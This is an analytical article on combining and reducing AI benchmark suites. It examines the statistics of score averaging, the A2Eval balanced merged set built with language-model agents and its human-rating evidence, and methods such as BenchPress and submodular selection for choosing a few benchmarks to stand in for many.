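Take two standardized benchmark scores, $s_1$ and $s_2$, with correlation $\rho$, and combine them into $c = w_1s_1 + w_2s_2$ with positive weights. The aim is for $c$ to correlate well with both benchmarks, so what matters is the lower of the two correlations. Its highest possible value is

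$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}},$$

and equal weights achieve it. With $w_1 = w_2 = 1$, the covariance between $c$ and $s_1$ is $1+\rho$ and the variance of $c$ is $2+2\rho$, so their correlation is

$$\frac{1+\rho}{\sqrt{2+2\rho}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}.$$

By symmetry, $c$ correlates equally with $s_2$. Giving more weight to one benchmark raises the correlation with that benchmark but lowers it with the other, so no other weights can raise the lower of the two correlations.

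| Pair of benchmarks | Correlation between them | Best correlation of an average with both |
|---|---|---|
| BBH and MMLU-Pro | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| MATH and MuSR, all models | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Two unrelated benchmarks | 0 | 0.71 |
| MATH and MuSR, 188 selected models | −0.64 | 0.42 |

The values for the real benchmarks are approximate, because they come from rank correlations.

The average of the BBH and MMLU-Pro scores is an excellent substitute for either one, but so is the other score. For MATH and MuSR among the selected models, a correlation of 0.42 means the average accounts for only about 18% of the variance in each score. Averaging therefore loses the most information when two benchmarks measure different things, which is also when running both is most useful. Sha and Zhao advise anyone choosing among models of similar size to look at the MATH and MuSR scores separately.

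The same problem appears within a single model's scores on the Artificial Analysis index. Raschka lists Mistral Large 4 with a total of 26.0, made up of 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general ability, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. The total would be a poor guide to whether to use the model in a laboratory or an office.

### What repetition is good for

The best argument for pooling is that repeated measurement reduces error. One benchmark may use odd prompts, have too few questions or favour models trained on similar data. Averaging several benchmarks partly cancels out these quirks but preserves the signal from the ability the benchmarks all measure.

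The Spearman–Brown formula, which comes from research on educational and psychological tests, shows how quickly this happens. Suppose $m$ standardized benchmarks all correlate with one another at $r$. Each score then has a shared part with variance $r$ and a part of its own with variance $1-r$. Averaging leaves the shared variance at $r$ but reduces the variance from the benchmarks' own parts to $(1-r)/m$. The reliability of the average is then

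$$R_m = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)/m} = \frac{mr}{1+(m-1)r}.$$

The physical-AI suite has a mean rank correlation of 0.487. If every pair of its benchmarks had that correlation, $r$, suites of different sizes would give the following results. The last column is the correlation between the average and any one benchmark in it, $\sqrt{(1+(m-1)r)/m}$, which extends Sha and Zhao's formula to $m$ benchmarks.

| Number of benchmarks | Reliability of the average | Correlation of the average with each benchmark |
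|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 24 | 0.96 | 0.71 |

Going from four benchmarks to twelve raises the reliability from 0.79 to 0.92, which helps anyone who wants an overall ranking. But the returns diminish quickly. The second benchmark adds 0.17 to the reliability, while the twelfth adds less than 0.01 and may cost just as much to run.

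Meanwhile, the average becomes a worse guide to each benchmark. With twelve benchmarks, what is specific to any one of them makes up about 0.7% of the average's variance, so a model could be exceptionally good or bad at it and hardly move in the ranking. If a second benchmark tested the same specific ability, that ability's share would nearly quadruple, to about 2.7%, because the two contributions would add instead of partly cancelling. The formula treats everything outside the shared part as error, but in the physical-AI suite, some of it is real skill at pointing or understanding video.

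Other tests also measure what the benchmarks in this suite have in common. Navasardyan and Davtyan found that the main component of the twelve physical benchmarks had a rank correlation of 0.95 with MMStar, one of their nine general measures, across the 29 models with MMStar scores. MMStar alone would have ranked those models in nearly the same order as the main component.

More tests of the same kind would make that order slightly more precise but would add little coverage. None of the twelve benchmarks measures whether a model can complete a task on a physical robot, so that ability would remain untested even if reliability were 1.

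## How does A2Eval merge ten benchmarks into one balanced set?

A2Eval sorts the items of several benchmarks by ability and keeps about the same number for each ability. Zhang and colleagues tried it on ten benchmarks for models that answer questions about images and videos and could help control robots. Eight are also in the physical-AI suite that Navasardyan and Davtyan studied. The other two are COSMOS, which includes questions such as what a robot should do next, and EgoSchema, which tests understanding of long videos.

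The method uses only the items and the benchmarks' descriptions, so it works even for benchmarks that few models have been tested on. But it can't detect when two groups of items that look different rank models the same way.

### Agreeing on a list of abilities

Three language-model agents produce the list:

1. The *Proposer* (Google's Gemini 3 Pro) reads descriptions of the benchmarks and writes a list of capability dimensions with short definitions.
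2. The *Reviewer* (also Gemini 3 Pro) criticises the list, and the Proposer revises it. The Proposer also sees a record of earlier lists and criticisms, so that it doesn't return to a rejected idea. The two repeat this until the list stops changing.
3. The *Assigner* (OpenAI's GPT-4o) sorts every item under the list, takes a sample for each ability and counts the results.
4. The Reviewer uses these counts in its next criticism, and the cycle starts again. It ends when a full round leaves the list unchanged.

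The final list has eight dimensions:

| Capability dimension | What it covers | Items in the pool | Items kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial and geometric reasoning | Position, orientation, containment | 10,565 (43.1%) | 500 (13.2%) |
| Perception and object grounding | Finding and identifying objects | 6,218 (25.4%) | 500 (13.2%) |
| Quantitative and numerical reasoning | Counting, estimating, comparing sizes | 3,185 (13.0%) | 500 (13.2%) |
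| Scene and action understanding | Places, activities, poses | 1,864 (7.6%) | 500 (13.2%) |
| Decision and task planning | Next steps and sub-goals | 1,104 (4.5%) | 500 (13.2%) |
| Affordance and function reasoning | What someone can do with an object | 773 (3.2%) | 500 (13.2%) |
| Dynamic scene reasoning | Order of events, changes over time | 425 (1.7%) | 425 (11.2%) |
| Physical and causal reasoning | Stability, support, collisions | 366 (1.5%) | 366 (9.7%) |

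Another 19 items fit none of the eight, and A2Eval drops them. The total falls from 24,519 items to 3,781, a cut of 85%. (The last column actually adds up to 3,791, and the paper doesn't explain the difference of ten.)

The 19 leftover items show that the list fits the pool. Zhang and colleagues take them as evidence that the list is complete, but an ability that no item tests can't turn up among the leftovers. The Reviewer is also unlikely to notice such a gap. The paper mentions coverage among its criteria, but the published prompt has the Reviewer check only whether the dimensions are specific to the field, whether any overlap enough to be merged, and whether any have too few items. An ability with few items may therefore be merged into a neighbouring one, even though it may be the one that most needs new questions.

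It is also unclear how many of the dimensions the agents discovered independently. Seven of the eight names match a list of nine in *Pelican-VL 1.0* (2025), a report on a robotics model that several of the same researchers had published three months earlier. A2Eval differs mainly in having one dimension for dynamic scenes, where the older list had separate ones for reasoning about time and for consistency between objects. The published prompts don't contain the older list, so the agents may have arrived at similar categories on their own. Zhang and colleagues don't report rerunning the process to see whether it would produce the same eight.

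### Labelling the items

Five GPT-4o "voters" separately label each item with its single most relevant dimension, or "other", and the majority decides. Voting removes occasional errors, but five copies of one model will probably share the same misunderstandings. A single label also leaves out the other abilities that an item requires.

Five experts checked the labels on 100 items for each dimension. The average kappa between the automatic labels and the experts' majority decision was 0.78, and the experts agreed with one another at 0.80. If half of the 100 items had the label, a kappa of 0.78 would mean that about 89% of the decisions matched.

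The true agreement is probably lower, because the experts corrected labels that GPT-4o had proposed rather than labeling from scratch. GPT-4o had also produced the labels being checked, so an expert who accepted a doubtful suggestion would raise the measured agreement. All five experts saw suggestions from the same model, so accepting them would also raise the experts' agreement with one another.

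The check is also poor at finding missed items in rare categories. Physical and causal reasoning has 366 items, which leaves 24,153 with other labels. If 2% of those belonged in that category, A2Eval would have missed about 480 items, more than it found, but a random sample of 50 would contain only about one of them.

The older labels in *Pelican-VL 1.0* suggest that this concern is real. That paper sorted 27,667 items from ten public datasets, probably mostly the same ones that A2Eval merges.

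| Ability | *Pelican-VL 1.0* | A2Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial and geometric reasoning | 30.6% | 43.1% |
| Quantitative and numerical reasoning | 22.2% | 13.0% |
| Scene and action understanding | 19.4% | 7.6% |
| Time, change and consistency | 14.9% | 1.7% |
| Perception and object grounding | 3.8% | 25.4% |
| Physical and causal reasoning | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| Decision and task planning | 3.3% | 4.5% |
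| Affordance and function reasoning | 2.3% | 3.2% |

Perception items rise from 1,047 in the older count to 6,218 in A2Eval, but the two pools differ in size by only about 3,000 items. If the datasets are largely the same, different category definitions must account for much of the rise. The older count had more than 500 items in every category, including 979 for physical and causal reasoning, so the shortage of physical items in A2Eval may partly result from its labelling.

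### Choosing 500 items per ability

Next, A2Eval removes items that resemble one another. It embeds each item's text with a small sentence model and its images with CLIP, a model that represents pictures and captions in the same way. It then joins the two embeddings into one list of numbers. For a video, it averages the embeddings of 32 frames, which discards their order.

Within each dimension, an algorithm then groups the embeddings into 500 clusters. From each cluster $C_j$ with centre $\mu_j$, A2Eval keeps the item whose embedding $x$ is nearest to the centre:

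$$\arg\min_{x \in C_j} \lVert x - \mu_j \rVert.$$

Taking one item per cluster represents rare and common question types equally, whereas a random sample would contain many questions of the most common type.

The amount of repetition this removes varies by dimension. Spatial clusters average 21 items, so A2Eval discards about 20 for each one it keeps. Affordance clusters average only 1.5 items. The two smallest dimensions have fewer than 500 items, so A2Eval keeps every item in them, including any duplicates.

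Merging can't add items for an ability that the original benchmarks rarely test. Physical and causal reasoning rises from 1.5% to 9.7% of the set only because A2Eval removes other items. The same 366 items remain, so a model that gets 60% of them right still has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points on that ability.

A model's overall score is the average of its eight ability scores, so physical reasoning counts for 12.5% of the total, even though it supplies 9.7% of the items. Each physical reasoning item counts about eight times as much as it would in a simple union of the ten benchmarks, so a faulty or mislabelled one also distorts the score about eight times as much.

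### Running the mixed formats

The ten benchmarks differ in their inputs and scoring methods, so a merged set needs code that handles all of them. Another agent, the *Eval Agent*, writes this code in two parts, one that loads a model and collects its answers and one that scores them. A separate program runs the code on a few items and returns any error messages, and the agent revises the code until it works.

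Code can run without errors and still score answers wrongly, so Zhang and colleagues compared the final scores of three models with those from reference code. The scores differed by 3.1% on average. For a model that scores 62, this would be about 1.9 points. The fourth to eighth models in A2Eval's ranking are only 1.1 points apart. The errors would matter less if they shifted all models' scores in the same direction.

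### Time saved

Testing the seven models that Zhang and colleagues timed took 77% less time in total on the merged set than on the ten benchmarks. On eight GPUs, the time for the largest Qwen3-VL "thinking" model (which reasons at length before it answers) fell from 412.9 hours to 89.4. The time for the smallest of the seven fell from 2.4 hours to 0.7.

Evaluation time fell less than the number of items. The merged set has 6.5 times fewer items, but the largest model took about 40% longer per item, perhaps because the set has a larger share of videos or of questions that need long reasoning.

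These times leave out the work of building the set. GPT-4o votes five times on each of the 24,519 items, which makes about 123,000 classifications for every round of labelling. A team that tests many large models would soon make up for this work, but a team testing a single small model might be better off running the full benchmarks.

### Rankings of 13 models

Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models on both the merged set and the original benchmarks, and asked people to rate plans the models wrote.

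| Model | Merged set | Original benchmarks | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 65.97 | 61.26 | 87.9 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 65.68 | 56.76 | 63.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 65.52 | 55.16 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B Thinking | 62.58 | 54.14 | 71.2 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 62.37 | 55.01 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 61.88 | 55.39 | 77.4 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 61.79 | 51.38 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B Instruct | 61.47 | 48.36 | 62.5 |
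| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.98 | 48.84 | 61.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54.76 | 51.07 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.77 | 47.24 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.22 | 44.26 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 39.39 | 37.62 | 50.4 |

The merged set ranks the models much as the original benchmarks do, with a Spearman's rho of 0.94. Of the 78 pairs of models, 71 are in the same order. This is a good result for a set with 15% of the items, but the models range from 3 billion to 241 billion parameters, so almost any reasonable test would put most of them in roughly the right order.

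Zhang and colleagues argue that the merged ranking is better than the original because it correlates more strongly with the human ratings (rho of 0.85 versus 0.83).

### How much the human ratings prove

For the human ratings, each model received eight videos of 15 to 30 seconds, set in places such as a home, a warehouse and a hospital, and wrote a step-by-step plan for a robot. In the home, for example, the robot had to put shoes on a rack, throw away the rubbish on a table and load dirty clothes into a washing machine. At least three to five people rated each plan from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, without knowing which model had written it.

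With only 13 models, the rise in Spearman's rho from 0.83 to 0.85 is tiny. Rho here is $1 - S/364$, where $S$ is the sum of the squared differences in rank, so it rises by 0.02 when $S$ falls by only about 7. From the scores in the table, $S$ is 62 for the original benchmarks and 56 for the merged set. The merged set ranks 67 of the 78 pairs of models in the same order as humans do, compared with 64 for the original benchmarks.

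A small change in two models' scores could reverse this result. Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct is sixth on the merged set and InternVL3.5-30B is seventh, only 0.09 points behind. InternVL3.5-30B would close that gap with four more correct answers within one 500-item ability. If the two models changed places, $S$ would rise to 74 and rho would fall to 0.80, below the original benchmarks' 0.83.

Running the test again could produce such a swap. Zhang and colleagues write that all models gave their most likely answer each time, but their appendix lists settings for the Qwen3-VL models that add randomness. They report no repeated runs or confidence intervals. With 13 models, a rough 95% interval for a rho of 0.85 runs from 0.56 to 0.95. The difference between the two tests is less uncertain because they use the same models and human ratings, but chance could still easily produce a difference of 0.02.

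Most of the disagreement with the human ratings is the same for the merged set and the original benchmarks. Both rank InternVL3.5-30B seventh and InternVL3.5-241B second, while the human ratings place them twelfth and sixth. These two models account for 41 of the 56 points in $S$ for the merged set and 41 of the 62 for the original benchmarks. They seem to answer short questions better than they write plans, and rebalancing the questions did not correct for that.

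The paper also compares A2Eval with two simpler ways of sampling:

| Sampling method | Rho with original benchmarks | Rho with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original proportions | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Balance the abilities, then sample evenly at random | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Balance the abilities, then take one item per cluster (A2Eval) | 0.94 | 0.85 |

On these figures, balancing the abilities without clustering did slightly worse than the original benchmarks' 0.83. Clustering added 0.03, which is less than the effect of swapping the two models that are 0.09 points apart. Random samples also vary, and the paper gives only one result for each method. Repeating the draws a hundred times would show whether 0.85 is unusual. Zhang and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that their code and data would be public "soon", which would let other teams run this test.

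Even a larger gain would be hard to interpret, because the human criteria closely follow A2Eval's own dimensions. Raters used eight equally weighted criteria: planning, scene understanding, object grounding, physical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning, and two about time and change. Affordances were the only A2Eval dimension without a matching criterion. A test that gives equal weight to nearly the same abilities should agree with these ratings somewhat better than one that doesn't, whether or not equal weights are a good idea. A better check would be to ask people which plan they preferred overall, or to have robots carry out the plans.

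### Why two models changed places

The paper's main example of a corrected ranking compares Qwen3-VL-30B Instruct with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an older but larger model. The older model leads by 51.07 to 48.36 on the original benchmarks, but the newer one leads by 61.47 to 54.76 on the merged set. The newer model also leads in the human ratings, by 62.5 to 61.3, but that gap is only about a twentieth of a point on the five-point scale.

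Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the balance of abilities. When they score each ability separately, the newer model leads by 21.5 points on physical reasoning and 11.1 on planning. These abilities make up 1.5% and 4.5% of the original pool, while spatial reasoning makes up 43.1%.

But the newer model also leads on spatial reasoning, by 67.45 to 49.06, so a pool full of spatial items should favour it. Weighting the eight ability scores by their shares of the original pool gives the newer model 61.7 and the older one 53.0, a lead of 8.7 points. Equal weights reduce that lead to 6.7 points, so balancing the abilities can't be what put the newer model ahead.

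The likelier cause is a failure on two pointing tests. *Pelican-VL 1.0* gives separate scores for both models on all ten benchmarks:

| | Qwen3-VL-30B Instruct | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Where2Place | 1.7 | 38.1 |
| RefSpatial-Bench | 0.6 | 24.7 |
| Average of the other eight | 58.5 | 56.2 |
| Average of all ten | 47.1 | 51.3 |

The averages of all ten benchmarks are close to the 48.36 and 51.07 in A2Eval. For two other models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, the averages are within 0.1 points of A2Eval's "original" scores. So the "original" score is almost certainly a plain average of the ten benchmarks. It isn't a simple union, and the number of items for each ability didn't determine its weight.

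In a plain average of the ten benchmarks, the two pointing tests get a fifth of the weight, although they contain only 300 items. In a simple union of all 24,519 items, they would get about 1%. In the merged set, they would get at most 7.5%, even if all 300 items were kept under perception and spatial reasoning. The newer model therefore probably moved ahead because its pointing scores counted for less, and it would probably have been ahead in a simple union too.

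Those pointing scores are also suspiciously low. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives the same model 53.1 on RefSpatial-Bench, not 0.6. Using that score would raise the model's ten-benchmark average to 52.3, enough to beat the older model without any merging. *Pelican-VL 1.0* marks its own figures as unusually low and suggests the model may have needed a different prompt.

The coordinate format may be the cause. According to *LookAnything* (2026), a report on a model that works out where people are looking, Qwen2.5-VL gives positions in pixels, while Qwen3-VL uses a scale from 0 to 1,000 whatever the image size. In a picture 2,000 pixels wide, a cup in the middle is at 1,000 in the first system and 500 in the second. A scoring program written for pixel coordinates would treat 500 as a point a quarter of the way across and mark the answer wrong.

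The format of the request also affects scores. *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a small Qwen3-VL model located things correctly 59.5% of the time when asked for coordinates on its usual scale, but only 20.0% when asked for pixels. Format may not be the whole explanation, since the largest Qwen3-VL Instruct model scored 40.0 on Where2Place in the *Pelican-VL 1.0* tests. But if the explanation is right, the original ranking contained a measurement error, and merging the benchmarks reduced the error's effect without correcting it.

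The 21.5-point lead on physical reasoning is also doubtful, because the column headings in the paper's table of ability scores may be mixed up. If the 366 physical reasoning items are each marked right or wrong, every score must be a multiple of 1/366, or about 0.27 points. None of the 13 scores listed under physical reasoning fits this pattern, but 12 of the 13 listed under affordances do, even though that ability is supposed to have 500 items. If the affordance column contains the physical reasoning results, the older model leads on physical reasoning by 7.1 points.

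Even if the column headings were mixed up, the paper's explanation of the reversal would still fail. The newer model would still lead under the original pool's weights in any arrangement of the headings that puts the 366-item weight on the column that fits it.

### Equal weights

A2Eval gives each ability an eighth of the score, and the top of the ranking depends on this choice. Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking leads InternVL3.5-241B by only 0.29 points, but InternVL is 3.3 points better on the scores listed under planning. If planning counted twice, InternVL would rank first, by 66.33 to 66.23.

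The weights also depend on how the agents divide up the abilities. Two of the nine categories in *Pelican-VL 1.0* cover time, change and consistency, so equal weights would give these topics 22% of the score. A2Eval treats them as one ability, which gets 12.5%.

Some of the eight labels may also overlap, as the subjects of MMLU-Pro do. Zhang and colleagues argue that the eight dimensions are independent because their definitions describe different kinds of reasoning, but they don't test this on the scores. In their table, the 13 models rank almost identically on physical reasoning, planning and dynamic scenes. The rho for each pair is between 0.92 and 0.95, above the 0.9 threshold that Sha and Zhao suggest for suspecting redundancy. The rho between physical reasoning and perception is only 0.51.

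The three similar columns make up three-eighths of the weight. General ability may explain much of their agreement. But if the three measure much the same thing, A2Eval still counts one ability three times, even though it has removed repeated questions within each ability.

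## How can a few whole benchmarks stand in for a large suite?

A2Eval needs every item of every benchmark, plus code that runs them all together. A simpler way to shrink a suite is to run a few of its benchmarks unchanged and skip the rest. Choosing them requires only a score matrix, which anyone can compile from published results, and their scores remain comparable with older scores.

Some methods select benchmarks that each add new information. Others select benchmarks whose scores predict scores on the ones left out. These aims can lead to different choices.

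### Choosing for spread and new information

Navasardyan and Davtyan build a small physical-AI suite one benchmark at a time. If $S$ is the set chosen so far, the value of adding benchmark $b$ is

$$U(b \mid S) = g(b)\,\big(1 - R^2(b \sim S)\big).$$

Here $g$ is the *Gini coefficient* of the models' scores, a measure of spread. It equals the average gap between two models' scores divided by twice the average score. $R^2$ is the share of the benchmark's variance that a linear regression on the chosen benchmarks reproduces. The two parts are multiplied, so a benchmark has zero value if all models score the same on it or if the chosen benchmarks already determine its scores.

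At each step, the benchmark with the highest value joins the set:

| Step | Benchmark | Gini | $R^2$ from those already chosen | Value | Running total | Models in the regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RefSpatial-Bench | 0.343 | 0.000 | 0.343 | 38.8% | 51 |
| 2 | MindCube | 0.153 | 0.087 | 0.140 | 54.6% | 42 |
| 3 | VSI-Bench | 0.153 | 0.254 | 0.114 | 67.5% | 42 |
| 4 | BLINK | 0.106 | 0.087 | 0.097 | 78.5% | 33 |
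| 5 | Where2Place | 0.265 | 0.783 | 0.058 | 85.0% | 32 |
| 6 | RealWorldQA | 0.069 | 0.442 | 0.038 | 89.4% | 28 |
| 7 | SAT | 0.097 | 0.668 | 0.032 | 93.0% | 28 |
| 8 | OmniSpatial | 0.071 | 0.673 | 0.023 | 95.6% | 27 |
| 9 | RoboSpatial | 0.103 | 0.816 | 0.019 | 97.8% | 27 |
| 10 | EmbSpatial-Bench | 0.057 | 0.824 | 0.010 | 98.9% | 27 |
| 11 | ERQA | 0.104 | 0.946 | 0.006 | 99.5% | 27 |
| 12 | CV-Bench | 0.039 | 0.895 | 0.004 | 100.0% | 27 |

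Where2Place has the second-widest spread, but it repeats much of RefSpatial-Bench, the other pointing test. By step 5, the four chosen benchmarks account for 78.3% of Where2Place's variance, so its value is only 0.265 × 0.217 = 0.058.

Navasardyan and Davtyan stop after four benchmarks, which account for 78.5% of the total of the twelve values in the table. This percentage doesn't measure how accurately the four benchmarks rank models. The researchers rank their 51 models on the four, but they don't report how well this ranking matches the one from all twelve, and they don't test their choice of benchmarks on later models. The top-ranked model has scores on only three of the four.

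The choice of benchmarks doesn't depend much on which one is picked first. Starting with VSI-Bench, BLINK or RefSpatial-Bench leads to the same four benchmarks. Starting with Where2Place still leads to RefSpatial-Bench, in fourth place, but leaves out BLINK. MindCube and VSI-Bench are among the first four in every run.

### Problems with this rule

For the same standard deviation, the Gini coefficient is higher when the average score is lower. Scores on MindCube and SAT both have a standard deviation of 11.7 points, but MindCube's Gini is 0.153 and SAT's is 0.097, because the average score is 42.2 on MindCube and 68.6 on SAT. Navasardyan and Davtyan want to penalise benchmarks that models have nearly mastered, and the Gini coefficient does this. But the coefficient also depends on whether the scores count right or wrong answers.

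Scoring models by the percentage of wrong answers instead of right ones leaves the gaps between them unchanged but multiplies the Gini by $\bar s/(100-\bar s)$, where $\bar s$ is the average score. SAT would then have the highest Gini, at 0.212, and would be picked first instead of seventh. RefSpatial-Bench would fall from 0.343 to 0.146, and CV-Bench would rise from last place to fourth. The standard deviation is the same either way, but it would put Where2Place first. Navasardyan and Davtyan acknowledge that they did not try another measure of spread.

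A wide spread of scores can also come from faulty testing. The lowest RefSpatial-Bench score in the matrix is 0.3, and a wrong coordinate format can produce a score that low. Such failures make a benchmark look better at separating models than it is.

The $R^2$ values in the later steps are also too high, because the regressions use many predictors and few models, with no models held out. This makes the late benchmarks look more redundant than they are. For ERQA, with ten predictors and 27 models, $R^2$ is 0.946, compared with 0.706 in the earlier held-out test. The standard adjustment for the number of predictors would lower the first four benchmarks' share from 78.5% to about 74%, so the bias is too small to discredit the set.

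A bigger practical problem is that the rule doesn't account for how many questions each benchmark has. It selects MindCube, which has 61% of the questions outside VSI-Bench, so dropping eight of the twelve benchmarks removes only 28% of those questions.

### Predicting the skipped scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos try to recover the skipped scores instead of giving them up. Their program, BenchPress, fills in the gaps in their sparse matrix of 84 models and 133 benchmarks:

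1. It converts each percentage score $s$ to $\log\big(s/(100-s)\big)$. This stretches the ends of the scale, so that going from 90 to 95 counts for more than going from 50 to 55.
2. It standardizes each benchmark's scores.
3. It makes a first estimate from the model's average and the benchmark's average, then corrects it with two numbers for the model and two for the benchmark.
4. It converts the result back to the original scale.

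The prediction for model $m$ on benchmark $b$, before the last step, is

$$\hat x_{mb} = \bar x_m + \bar x_b - \bar x + u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2},$$

where $\bar x_m$, $\bar x_b$ and $\bar x$ are the averages for the model, the benchmark and the whole matrix. The $u$ and $v$ terms allow for a model that is, say, better at coding than its average suggests. To find them, BenchPress holds the benchmarks' numbers fixed and fits the models' numbers to the known scores, then does the reverse, and repeats. A penalty on large numbers limits overfitting.

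Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of each model's known scores and used BenchPress to predict them. The median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 for guessing the benchmark's average. Some of the remaining error may come from differences in testing software, which can change a model's score by more than five points.

Some predictions miss by much more than the median error, though. BenchPress's intervals have to be about 27 points wide to contain the true score 90% of the time. BenchPress correctly ordered 92.1% of model pairs whose scores on a benchmark were at least five points apart, and 83.8% of all untied pairs. It identified only 72.4% of the models in the top tenth of a typical benchmark.

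### Which benchmarks to run

Zeng and Papailiopoulos call the benchmarks that someone actually runs *probes*. They choose probes greedily, each time adding the benchmark that most reduces the error over the whole matrix. When any benchmark is allowed, the first five are GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces (competitive programming), MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles). With these five, the median error is 3.93 points.

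The five benchmarks chosen from a list of 25 cheap ones are GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot (editing code in several languages), MATH-500 and AIME 2026 (a mathematics competition), with an error of 4.55. A search of all 53,130 possible sets of five from that list found one only slightly better, with an error of 4.47.

These errors probably understate the error for a new model, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the probes and measured the error on the same scores. They also counted each probe's own score as a perfect prediction. If every model had scores on all five probes, 16% of the predictions would be perfect for that reason alone. They warn that the probe sets apply only to their May 2026 matrix. GPQA Diamond, the first pick in both sets, is already saturated.

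### How well BenchPress predicts new models

A stricter test used 27 models released in 2025, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1. For each one, BenchPress used only older models' scores and a few of the new model's own scores. The typical prediction error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

The last figure is misleading because the known scores again count as errors of zero. Grok 3 Beta had 21 scores, so with ten known, its median error can't be higher than the smallest error among the eleven predictions, which is why it was only 0.5 points. The zeros matter least for the three models with more than 60 scores, whose errors with ten known scores were 4.2, 4.2 and 5.7 points.

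The known scores in this test were also selected at random, rather than taken from the recommended probes. The test therefore shows that a few scores help predict a new model's other scores, but not that the recommended five are a particularly good choice. It also included no models released in 2026, although Zeng and Papailiopoulos later updated the matrix and found a similar error, 4.4 points, on randomly hidden scores.

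### Benchmarks that BenchPress predicts badly

BenchPress does worse on benchmarks with widely spread scores, few tested models or no similar benchmark in the matrix. Removing all benchmarks with the same category label made no clear difference, so another benchmark helps if it ranks models similarly, whatever its topic.

To find benchmarks without a close relative, Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked up each benchmark's strongest correlation with any other. The weakest were:

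| Benchmark | Best single predictor | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (a suite of safety tests) | HumanEval | 0.62 |
| MRCR v1 (finding details in long conversations) | SimpleQA | 0.68 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | A graph-search test | −0.79 |
| OmniDocBench 1.5 (reading documents) | GDPval | 0.82 |
| ComplexFuncBench (calling software functions) | τ-bench Airline | 0.85 |

For ComplexFuncBench, the typical error from its best predictor was 11.4 points.

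Almost all the other benchmarks had a correlation above 0.85 with at least one other benchmark, but some of these correlations could be due to chance, because two benchmarks needed only five models in common to count. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks have about a 7% chance of a correlation stronger than 0.85, positive or negative, and the search picks the best of up to 132 candidates. For example, GDPval, a test of office work, and WideSearch, a test of web search, correlate at 0.99 on just five models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos caution that such figures mostly reflect strong models doing well at everything.

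### Coverage against information

*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) compares several rules for choosing benchmarks, using 11 score matrices. Each rule picks a few benchmarks based on the scores of most of the models. A linear formula based on the correlations then predicts the remaining models' scores on the other benchmarks.

The rules differ in what they reward. Two of them aim for coverage of the whole suite:

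- *Explained variance* adds up how much of every benchmark's variance the chosen set $A$ can reproduce, $\sum_j R^2(j \mid A)$.
- *Facility location* gives each benchmark credit only for its best single stand-in, $\sum_j \max_{i \in A} r_{ij}$, with negative correlations counted as zero. The name comes from the problem of placing warehouses so that every customer is near one.

Two others come from research on where to place sensors:

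- *Entropy* measures how uncertain the chosen scores are together. Each new pick is the benchmark that the chosen ones predict worst.
- *Mutual information* measures how much the chosen scores reveal about the rest, and vice versa. Its first pick is the benchmark that all the others together predict best.

Smola illustrates the difference with a small imaginary suite of three nearly identical chemistry tests, two other tests, a slightly noisy average of those two, and one test unrelated to the rest. Selecting by explained variance, facility location or entropy gives a chemistry test first, but the later choices differ.

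Suppose the two other tests are unrelated to each other, so their average explains about half the variance of each. If we ignore any weak link to chemistry, adding the average explains all of its own variance and about half of each test's, or 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 units. Adding the outlier explains only its own variance, 1 unit, so the coverage rules select the average. Entropy selects the outlier because the chemistry test doesn't help predict it. Mutual information starts with the average, but it selects a second chemistry test third, which adds almost nothing to the first chemistry test.

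Results on real matrices are consistent with this reasoning. The table gives the $R^2$ of predictions made from five chosen benchmarks. A negative value means the predictions are worse than guessing the average.

| Matrix | Facility location | Explained variance | Mutual information | Entropy | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 MMLU subjects, 5,452 models | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.890 |
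| 56 text-embedding tasks, 263 models | 0.767 | 0.790 | 0.767 | 0.746 | 0.744 |
| 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards, 118 models | 0.614 | 0.593 | 0.465 | 0.503 | 0.563 |
| 49 BenchPress benchmarks, 83 models | 0.053 | −0.085 | −0.059 | −0.300 | 0.120 |

Smola compared the rules in 32 combinations of matrix and number of benchmarks. Facility location was significantly better than mutual information in 15 and never significantly worse, with the same counts against entropy. Explained variance was significantly better than facility location in six, but by 0.005 at most. An earlier version of the paper recommended mutual information, but Smola withdrew that advice because it depended on how rounding errors had broken a tie in entropy's first pick.

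When benchmarks in the nine-leaderboard matrix are selected by mutual information, the first pick is usually Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat test judged by a language model. The other benchmarks appear to predict 95% of its variance, but its score predicts theirs with an $R^2$ of only 0.17, compared with 0.53 for the score on MMLU's astronomy questions.

Navasardyan and Davtyan's rule is the same as the entropy rule except for the Gini coefficient. Both select the benchmark that the benchmarks already chosen predict worst. BLINK comes fourth because the first three benchmarks reproduce only 8.7% of its variance. It may be a poor choice for predicting the eight skipped benchmarks, but for a profile of what a model can and can't do, it makes more sense to run BLINK than a benchmark that the others already predict.

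### When the choice hardly matters

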